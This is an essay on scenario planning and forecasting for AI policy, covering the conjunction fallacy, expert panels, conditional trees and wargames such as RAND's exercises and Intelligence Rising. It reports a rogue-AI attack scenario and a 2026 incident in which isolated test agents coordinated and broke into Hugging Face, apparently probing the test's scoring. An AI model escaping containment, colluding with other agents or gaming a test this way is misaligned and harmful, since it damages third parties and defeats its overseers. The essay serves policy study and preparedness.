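Readers tend to find a scenario likelier as it gains detail, because each detail gives them a reason to believe the next. A company's decision to turn away a government with money to spend seems natural once the reader knows about the licensing rule, though it might seem odd without it. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a combination of events likelier than one of its parts. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that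 the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although both events can't happen unless the suspension does.

The figure of 35 per cent assumes that the steps are independent, but the steps of a good scenario are connected, because its writer chose each to follow from the last. Suppose that all ten depend on whether present AI methods keep working, and that there is an 85 per cent chance they do. If they do, each step has a 99 per cent chance; if they don't, each has only a 39 per cent chance. Every step still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 77 per cent. It can't exceed 90 per cent however the steps are connected, because a path is never more likely than its least likely step. If some steps make others less likely, the chance of all ten can also fall well below 35 per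 cent.

A planner can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by asking how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened, then multiplying the answers. This is correct but hard to do well, because by the tenth step people have to imagine a world in which nine other things have changed, and most will keep picturing the present one.

An unlikely path doesn't make its end state unlikely, because other paths may lead there. A rival could reach it before Northgate, Northgate could sell access from the start, or the American government could build the system itself. Twelve mutually exclusive paths with a 3 per cent chance each would give the end state a 36 per cent chance. For the same reason, an objection to one event in AI 2027 counts more against that story than against a rapid takeoff. But if every path requires a particular step, the end state can't be likelier than that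 step. The ministry's diagram contains several steps like this, including making few uncorrected mistakes.

Estimating each path to a future separately can raise the total probability people give it. An official might give a 5 per cent chance to a future in which AI takes off but hardly anyone adopts it. If she is then asked separately about a takeoff in which access is restricted, one in which a law forbids using AI, and one in which the public boycotts it, she might answer 4, 3 and 3 per cent, which makes 10. Psychologists call this rise an unpacking effect. She may have learned something if she hadn't thought of a boycott before. But if she does the same for every future on the list, her total will pass 100 per cent, and some of her numbers must be wrong.

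Philip Tetlock, who has argued with Scoblic for combining scenarios with probabilities, studied expert political judgement. He found that after experts worked through scenarios, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes could add up to more than one. Each scenario seemed likelier because it had become easier to imagine, and the experts did not lower the other probabilities to compensate. Experts who drew on many different ideas were the most susceptible, although they were normally the better forecasters.

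To guard against this, the officials share out 100 points among slowed, continued and taken-off progress before they look at any story, and only then divide each share. The team kept 20 combinations and chose only five as scenarios, so together the five should get much less than 100 points. In the invented example they get 45. The officials are uncomfortable that their scenarios leave out more than half of what they expect, but it's better for the minister to know this than to assume one of the five must happen.

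### What happens to people who use scenarios

Researchers have seldom tested how scenarios affect the people who read them. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managerial judgement, all with students.

Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast quantities for a strategic issue they chose, such as profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, the students widened the ranges around their forecasts, which suggests that they had become less confident. He had no control group, though, so forecasting a second time might have widened the ranges even without scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the reverse. They had psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate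 50 years ahead, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. The MBA students probably knew more about their subjects, which may explain the difference.

In a laboratory study with students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently depending on how the same facts are worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that the decisions did improve. Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and made more profit, but successful companies may have more time and money for scenario planning.

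Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real recommendations at three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company heads, transport managers and government planners. A few days beforehand, each expert answered a questionnaire about which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of professions similar across groups. In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario, rated the investments in it and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and answered the questionnaire a third time.

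| Workshop | Answers compared | Measure | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | Answers given with the highest certainty | 46 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Ocean port | 285 | Average confidence | 81.1 per cent | 81.4 per cent |
| Federal agency | 351 | Choice of the least flexible strategy | 65 per cent | 50 per cent |

Average confidence hardly moved because some people became surer and others less sure, and these changes roughly cancelled out. At the state department 55 per cent of the individual judgements changed, and at the port nearly 70 per cent did.

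The morning session had a clearer effect, because people shifted their judgements towards whatever suited the one scenario they had read. At the port, 63 per cent of changed judgements became more favourable to an investment when the group had found it useful in its scenario, compared with 47 per cent overall. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Experts who had started out completely certain changed about 36 per cent of their judgements, about half the overall rate at the port.

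At the federal agency, the researchers offered four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. Support for specific projects fell by 15 percentage points, and support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Half the answers still favoured the least flexible choice, perhaps because the experts thought American infrastructure was too run-down to wait.

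These results are more useful than the student experiments because they come from real planners, but they also have weaknesses. There was no control group, because the agencies wanted everybody's advice. The experts used the scenarios only once and weren't answerable for the outcome. At the federal agency, only 27 people gave the 351 answers, but the statistical test treated the answers as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues also didn't set out to find whether the new judgements were better than the old ones.

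### Would AI scenarios do the same?

None of these experiments used scenarios about AI, so any transfer is a guess, and some effects are better candidates than others.

Reading a single scenario probably sways judgement about AI too, since nothing about the effect depends on freight. It may even be stronger, because a port manager can compare a story with decades of experience, while nobody has lived through a takeoff. An official who reads only Locked Door will think poorly of the computing centre, because in that scenario the country has the chips but lacks the model. The same centre looks farsighted in a scenario where foreign companies sell their models but run short of chips. The team therefore decides never to show the minister only one scenario.

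People who are already certain of their views will probably resist changing them in AI scenario exercises too. Many specialists have argued about AI timelines for years, and one workshop is unlikely to change their minds.

The shift towards flexibility is harder to judge. A transport agency that holds back its money for five years can usually still build the road, but in Locked Door, a ministry that waits until June 2030 to seek access has missed the March deadline for an agreement. If scenarios make officials prefer to keep their options open, that could be a mistake in a field where some options expire. There is no firm result on confidence to transfer, because the earlier experiments conflict and there was no overall change in the workshops.

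The inflated totals Tetlock described are the most likely problem, because people can imagine many routes for AI but have very few past cases to constrain their estimates. They are also the easiest problem to detect, by adding up the probabilities.

A ministry could test some of this on its own staff. In the invented example, the team gives Locked Door to a random half of 60 colleagues, then asks all 60 for the probability of the end state. A group that small would reveal only a large effect, but the officials are worried about a large effect.

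### What a standing panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is collecting regular forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public over three years.

In its first round in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way, although it can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected even less progress had to choose the slow scenario as the closest match.

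The Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, looking back, rather than how likely each scenario was. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. One expert might be sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everybody will. Both could reasonably answer 23 per cent, but the first is certain that "rapid" will not win a majority. The institute corrected its wording. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks that 23 per cent of panellists will say the world most closely matches rapid progress. Planners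 who run their own surveys can avoid the problem by asking for the probability that each scenario will be the best match.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates the panel has since given, in a round held in April and May 2026. The institute set a high bar for AGI, requiring a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

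Experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they consider 80 per cent likely. Multiplying by that 80 per cent gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, so the overall even-chance date is later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

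A planner who reports only the median forecast also hides how much experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each of these accounted for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts.

There is good reason to think the panel's forecasts are too slow, at least for test results. In the same 2026 round, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added a model with 3.1 hours to its chart before the survey closed. From there, the time horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even at the slowest of the ministry's three growth rates.

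That does not necessarily make the later dates wrong. People who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to forecast higher test scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe the tests measure the wrong things. This is largely why Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagrees with Eli Lifland. Another record score would give Erdil little reason to change his date, so a planner who wants to learn which of them is right needs to ask about something other than test scores.

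### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees to find such questions. A tree starts from a distant outcome and works back to earlier events, each with a numerical estimate of how much it would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

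The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that were at least 10 per cent likely by a nearer date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. They chose the best event, gave the probability of extinction they would forecast if it happened, and repeated the process for later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions. They turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

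A question scores well only if the event is reasonably likely and would also change the forecast. In symbols, with U for the final outcome and c for the earlier event, the value of the question is

P(c) × D(yes) + P(not c) × D(no)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probability of U is from the old one. Dividing by the largest value the question could possibly have gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average.

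McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions they drew from interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. Learning the answer would remove 6.3 per cent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best question from the platforms.

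The comparison slightly favours the method, because people on forecasting platforms usually ask about things that interest them for their own sake, not as clues to extinction. There were also only eight forecasters, and they made some of their estimates in under a minute. The main limitation is that the scores measure what people say would change their minds, and researchers can't begin to check whether it does until the first questions are settled in 2030. The scores are still useful as a warning, because even the best one means that a single early event would leave about 94 per cent of the uncertainty in place.

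People who disagree about AI risk need different forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* found that sceptics would respond mainly to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm, while worried experts cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI safe. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that two people may also divide the same problem into different parts, so a tree that makes sense to one may leave out everything that matters to the other. The simplest precaution for a planning team is to have people who disagree draw separate trees before anyone combines them.

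The interviewers found that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, duller ones. They also regretted not asking how likely each event was. Without those probabilities, nobody can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other.

### The ministry's tree

In the invented example, the officials give their end state a 0.30 probability of arriving by the end of 2032. This is higher than the LEAP panel's dates imply, but the ministry's definition is easier to meet, because it covers only 20 occupations and sets no limit on cost.

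They want an early question that will be settled by the end of 2028, and choose whether a system can learn after deployment. In their diagram, this is only one way for a system to retain what it learns, so the end state could arrive without it. They count the ability as shown if a system gets markedly better over 50 projects for one client without its developer retraining it, and the improvement carries over to projects unlike those in its notes. They put the chance of this at 0.40. They will raise their forecast for the end state to 0.50 if it happens and lower it to 0.17 if it doesn't.

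| By the end of 2028 | Probability | New forecast for the end state | Contribution to the original forecast | Change in forecast | Contribution to expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 | up 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Ability not shown | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.102 | down 0.13 | 0.078 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.302 | | 0.158 |

The fourth column shows whether the numbers are consistent. The two branches add up to 0.302, which matches the original 0.30 apart from rounding. One official had first suggested 0.25 for the lower branch. That would have made the total 0.35, so the team would have had to change one of its other numbers or accept 0.35 as its estimate.

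The last column gives the expected movement, about 0.16, which is the average size of the change in either direction. The average change itself has to be zero, because the possible rise and the possible fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. If the officials expected to raise their forecast on average, they should raise it now.

A more dramatic question would be much less informative. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that, by 2028, a company will let AI run an entire research division for a year without staff, and that this would raise the forecast to 0.90. If it didn't happen, the forecast would slip to about 0.29. The expected movement across both outcomes would be only 0.024, and the team would almost certainly learn very little from waiting two years.

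The question about learning also scores better on the institute's more elaborate measure. By that measure, answering it would remove about 10 per cent of the officials' uncertainty. That is more than for the best question in the extinction study, but the comparison doesn't mean much, because the officials made up their numbers in an afternoon and their end state is much nearer.

The tree also doesn't show that learning after deployment causes the end state. The probability rises from 0.17 to 0.50 partly because the ability would be evidence about the general pace of progress. If the ministry paid a university to build a system only to pass the test, the officials would get the same "yes" but have much less reason to believe the 0.50. They write this beside the upper branch and note that the test must be run on a system built for ordinary customers.

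## Running the exercise with players

On the ministry team's invented page about early 2030, a chemistry professor's letter goes to officials who don't work with those following AI, and the minister asks Northgate for access three months too late. The team based these events on its own idea of how the ministry works, and rereading the page won't show whether the real officials would behave that way. A tabletop exercise gives the same facts to the people who hold those posts and lets them decide for themselves.

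### From the question to the debrief

The organiser needs a question they can answer by watching the players. "Would Northgate sell to us?" is a bad choice, because whoever plays Northgate will make up the answer. Instead, the team asks who in the government could secure access before the American licensing rule takes effect, and what would stop them.

The question determines the roles. Anyone whose agreement, money or information the minister would need gets a seat, and one person speaks for outsiders such as Northgate. The ministry invites 12 people, including the real heads of the technology teams in the trade, foreign and finance departments. They don't need to act a part. In RAND's AGI exercises, players represent the interests of a post without having to imitate anyone who has held it.

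The opening facts fit on one page and include only what these people would know in January 2030. They would know that Northgate has released nothing new for six months and that contract laboratories are unusually busy. RAND sets its crises only 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can tell players to assume the world is otherwise unchanged. The ministry is looking further ahead, so it has to list what has changed.

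The facilitator also introduces timed developments, which game designers call injects. The facilitator announces the licensing rule after 35 minutes and the two allies' licences after 70. One player gets the professor's letter in an envelope at the start, and no other player knows it exists.

After each development, the players either discuss what to do or make formal moves, with an umpire deciding the results. The ministry chooses discussion, but everyone first spends two minutes writing down what they would do, because a senior person who speaks first can decide the answer for everyone.

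One notetaker records who claims the authority to act, and another records every request for information that nobody can supply. RAND's notetakers look for the issues that decisions depend on, the capabilities that players want, and "playbooks", meaning plans prepared in advance for a type of crisis. They also note needs that the discussion only implies. Identifying these takes judgement, so the ministry's notetakers mark which needs the players voiced and which the notetakers inferred.

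The debrief takes the last 25 minutes. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their first response in light of later events, and some groups then work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. The ministry's facilitator will ask what each player believed in March before revealing the rest of the story, because players who know the ending may wrongly remember having suspected Northgate all along.

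### Free discussion or fixed rules

A discussion is easy to run and lets players propose anything, but they don't have to face the consequences of their proposals. If the second half of the story is already written, a foolish decision in the first half doesn't affect what happens later. In a game with rules, moves use up limited resources and opponents respond, so mistakes have consequences. However, the designer decided which moves would work, so players spend part of the session discovering what the designer believes.

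Two well-documented series, RAND's "Day After AGI" and Intelligence Rising, show the difference. Intelligence Rising is a game about an AI race that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began to develop in 2017 and 2018. Its facilitators describe it in Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

| | Day After AGI | Intelligence Rising |
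|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | About four and a half hours on average |
| Players | 10 to 16, usually one committee | Usually 8 to 12, in competing teams |
| Time covered | One week, in the Robot Insurgency scenario | Two years in each turn |
| What players do | Discuss and recommend | Choose actions and allocate research |
| What decides the outcome | A prepared story | Moves, dice and the facilitator's judgement |
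| Main purpose | Find missing capabilities and plans | Teach players about the risks and explore possible futures |

Larger wargames can last a week and take a year or more to plan, so a scenario about AI may be out of date by the time it is played.

The question an exercise is meant to answer should decide its format. RAND built another game, Tsunami, to explore how developing and deploying AGI would affect relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons from it about game design and how nations might behave. Players have to deal with AGI while their countries face economic, military and cultural problems, so they must divide their attention as leaders would. A two-hour session about one emergency leaves this out. A designer who wants to study it has to give players problems besides AI and enough time for one decision to affect the next.

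### Why RAND starts with a crisis

RAND's researchers think the American government is more likely to develop AGI policy in response to incidents than in advance. Each of their scenarios is therefore both an acute crisis and a stage the world might pass through on the way to transformative AI. In Two Moonshots, for example, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it first and asks for government support. The players have to handle that emergency, but their answers may also be useful if a company makes such a claim in a quite different situation.

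This approach favours sudden changes. Nobody would call an emergency meeting if a country's science graduates found it slightly harder to get work each year.

Players don't need to prepare, so RAND can run the exercise often. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that is about 13 players per session and a total attendance of about 700, though some people may have played more than once.

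### Four committees and a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and they did not communicate.

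Current or former officials filled 17 of the sessions' 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. The mix varied widely between groups. One consisted of 11 officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

All four groups got stuck on who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Because they could hardly do both, they asked for a much faster way to trace such attacks. They also listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

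Every group also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but the players didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on whether citizens should start destroying robots.

The dilemma over China is the most valuable result, because it holds whether or not the players understood AI. But it was prominent partly because the designers left the attacker's identity out of the first turn.

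Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the players were relying on to coordinate their response. This is a good reason to repeat a session with several groups. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing such a flaw, four groups will all miss it 32 per cent of the time, and ten groups only 6 per cent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

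Part of the premise has since happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

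In the exercise, RAND's players waited a week to learn that AI agents were responsible. OpenAI reached the same conclusion nine days after the real attack began. In both cases, many agents acted together without anyone telling them to.

The real attack was much smaller than the one in the scenario, where the agents disrupted power and water supplies and had spread too far to contain easily. The real agents broke into a company, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them. Their motive was also easier to establish. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. RAND's players knew nothing about their attacker's aims and asked for an analysis of its psychology. METR's report provided something like that for the real attack, but it came more than six weeks later, and the players had to advise the president the same day.

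The players asked for a way to analyse rogue AI, but were unsure whether the government should build its own capability or arrange quick access to the companies' experts. In this incident the developer identified the agents, which favours arrangements with companies, at least when the AI system's owner is willing to look and to admit what it finds.

The July 2026 break-in showed that uncontrolled agents are not pure science fiction, but one break-in is little evidence of how likely an attack on the scale of Robot Insurgency is. The four sessions provide no evidence of that likelihood, because the players had to accept the attack as a fact.

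### Use it or lose it

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's report, describes six sessions from 2025 of Cyber Surprise, a scenario about a Chinese AI system that writes and repairs software. As the system comes into use, it repairs the weaknesses that American intelligence had exploited in Chinese networks, and the Americans lose their long-standing access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, as well as Taiwan, just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards China but is not conclusive.

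Many players wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging the system, using the remaining access before it disappeared, or even stealing the model. Several said America had to use its advantage or lose it. The players lacked reliable information about how capable the Chinese system was and how close American companies were to matching it.

The players' aggression doesn't show that real leaders would be as aggressive. The designers had given the players a disappearing advantage, which puts pressure on anyone to act quickly, and the players would not have to live through a war. But real officials in the same position could make the same argument for acting quickly, and an adviser who has heard it in an exercise has time to prepare a reply.

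In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, players' choices depended heavily on what they already believed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those more worried about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players' definitions of AGI and their sense of the time available also mattered, as in the wargames that Sarma and colleagues described. An organiser should therefore ask players about these beliefs beforehand and record the answers, because otherwise a change in the mix of players can easily be mistaken for a change in the results.

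### The reports that combine scenarios

In 2026 RAND began pooling its sessions in reports. One covers 26 games about the economy and society, another covers 26 games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and a third covers 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. The counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some games twice. A scenario called Business and Civil Society appears in both reports of 26 games, and the European games ran during months that the five-scenario report also covers.

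RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) is the most informative about what players concluded. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond. They expected income tax revenue to fall just as governments needed to spend more. They also saw no easy way to handle competition with China, because adopting AI rapidly might cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly might mean falling behind. The report recommends emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses pass a set level, and government experts who can evaluate AI without relying on its developers.

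RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. They also realised that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

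These reports mix what players learned from the exercise with assumptions that were built into the scenario or that players already held. Players can discover that nobody has told a state governor whom to call, but not that AI will destroy jobs quickly, because that was either part of the scenario or something they believed when they arrived. The Societal Warfare report lists as a finding that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. That may well be true, but the exercise didn't test it, since the players were former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, and none of them was there to be persuaded by propaganda.

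The method also shapes the results. RAND's notetakers record what players say in a standard template, and the analysts look for the capabilities and playbooks that players want, so every scenario produces a list of things the government lacks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists better biological surveillance and more intelligence work. RAND's players don't have to pay for any of it. To avoid this, the ministry team gives its players a budget, and anyone who asks for a new unit must say what to cut.

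An AI tool combined the notes from the 26 economic games, and people then checked the result. This is a practical way to handle so much material, but the organiser should also count how many groups raised each point, because a summary can make a remark from two groups read like the view of all 26.

A smaller European series is closer to the ministry's situation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model with few safeguards appeared. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the government's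 influence over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

The officials spent much of their time arguing about whether they had a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Both results are fairly strong evidence because the players were senior officials describing gaps in their own governments' preparations.

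### How Intelligence Rising models progress

In Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its AI researchers. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

In the exercise, AI advances along a "technology tree", a diagram of which inventions depend on which. The first version of the tree mapped many dependencies. The later version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world, and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. Teams advance through each lane one level at a time. New levels make products possible, including automated hacking and autonomous weapons, and bring "concerns", the harmful effects that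 teams may try to reduce.

At the fourth and last level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, either as one system that pursues goals or as a broad collection of AI services. Whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll and partly on the teams' earlier safety research. Several teams often reach this level together, and each rolls separately. One unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If two systems each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64 per cent of the time.

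The tree resembles the ministry's diagram of abilities but allows for far less uncertainty. The ministry drew alternative routes and three versions of the lower part because experts disagree about how progress will happen. A game needs one set of rules that people can learn in a few minutes, so its designers have to choose. They made progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. They now think the faster pace was more accurate.

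### Lessons from 43 games

Three facilitators, who also helped design the game, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An outside researcher then helped them compare what they remembered.

Governments and companies stealing models or research secrets from one another was among the most common events, and victims often found out only near the end of the game. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. When one side was about to win, the other often attacked to stop it, fearing life under a rival's AI. In the few games where governments agreed to slow down or to build the technology together, somebody usually cheated.

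Companies talked to governments a great deal about safety but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team the chance to delay its final system because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players were already worried about AI before the game. Games tended to end better when players paused earlier, before anyone was close to the final system. The best results usually followed years of trust-building and an agreement that each side could verify.

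Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that governments reacted too late, and that global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted first, and gave each government only two policy actions every two years. The players confirmed that the rules worked as intended.

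The players' refusal to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed a delay. But a player who has spent an afternoon trying to win may want to see how the game ends, and a real chief executive has more to lose.

Most of the facilitators' material came from memory. They filled in the report form for 17 of the 43 games and had also written a client report for about a quarter of the games. They acknowledge these weaknesses and their own influence on the stories.

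The game includes only teams that do their own advanced AI research. Its designers tried adding other teams, but found that these had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. A ministry in a smaller country would therefore learn about the AI race from this game, but almost nothing about its own choices.

### What to believe afterwards

A commenter in the online discussion *wargaming agi development* doubts that games about AI are very useful, because they are much more speculative than military games. Someone replying agrees that they are speculative but argues that a game makes people consider several parts of a problem at once, which written arguments rarely do. Both are right, and the doubt matters more for some results than for others.

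Sessions are good at exposing gaps in authority and unclear roles, because someone can check these afterwards. If two officials each think the other can sign an agreement, a lawyer can find out who is right, even though the crisis was imaginary. Sessions also show which arguments people use under pressure, but not whether those arguments would persuade a real cabinet.

Exercises with players can't show how likely their premise is. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) claims that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. But the game is about racing, so however often its players race, the chance of a real race remains just as uncertain.

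Sessions also cannot show what real leaders would do. In Intelligence Rising, the players who represented China were usually careful about safety. But most games took place in Britain or the United States, no in-person game was held in China, and many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so this caution mostly shows how educated Westerners imagine China. Over the years the facilitators became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, which suggests that running a game can change facilitators' views as well as players'.

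Choosing players is another problem. RAND picked people for their experience and knowledge, often on the recommendation of earlier invitees or its own experts. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members are unusually concerned about AI's dangers. Such players make the discussion better informed, but their agreement is weak evidence of what other officials would think.

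Neither series had a control group, so nobody knows whether a dozen officials who read a two-page memo and talked for two hours would have listed the same missing powers. The freight workshops described earlier suggest that people favour whatever suits the one scenario they have just worked through, and a game may have the same effect.

RAND plans some future sessions of Robot Insurgency in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly. This would help researchers see whether the ability improves players' decisions, but they would need many sessions. Suppose eight groups play, four with the ability and four without, and four of the eight ask China for help. If three of those four had the ability, that would be very weak evidence that it made a difference, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The result would be hard to dismiss only if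 all four were on the same side, which would happen by chance one time in 35. Researchers have to count groups rather than players, because people in the same room influence one another.

### The ministry plays twice

The team in the invented example can afford two sessions, with different people in each.

In the first run, the player who holds the professor's letter drafts a polite reply and doesn't mention the letter for 50 minutes. In the second, the letter comes up within five minutes because that player's husband runs a contract laboratory. The officials now describe this part of their story as something that could happen, and no longer call it typical.

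Both groups get into the same argument about the American licence, with the trade official and the foreign ministry's official each saying that the other's ministry negotiates such things. A government lawyer takes a week to establish that neither ministry may promise anything in return without the cabinet's approval, which normally takes two months. This legal position doesn't depend on the number of sessions, though two would be far too few to establish how officials generally behave.

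The player who speaks for Northgate refuses every offer in the first session. In the second, a different player agrees to support the country's application for a licence in exchange for research access to anonymised hospital records. The team's written scenario had assumed that the country had nothing to offer, and none of the six officials had thought of hospital records, so they ask the health ministry whether the law would allow such a deal. Neither player's answer is evidence of what real AI companies intend.

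## Choosing warning signs and testing plans

After its two sessions, the team in the invented example can work out a deadline. In the Locked Door scenario, the minister needs an agreement on access to Northgate's systems before March 2030, when the American licensing rule takes effect. Cabinet approval takes two months and the officials allow six more for negotiation, so somebody has to start by July 2029. Nothing alarming has happened by then, because Northgate released a better model in June and nobody outside the company knows it won't release another for a year. The officials need evidence they could get by that summer, and must agree beforehand how they would respond to it.

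### What makes a good warning sign

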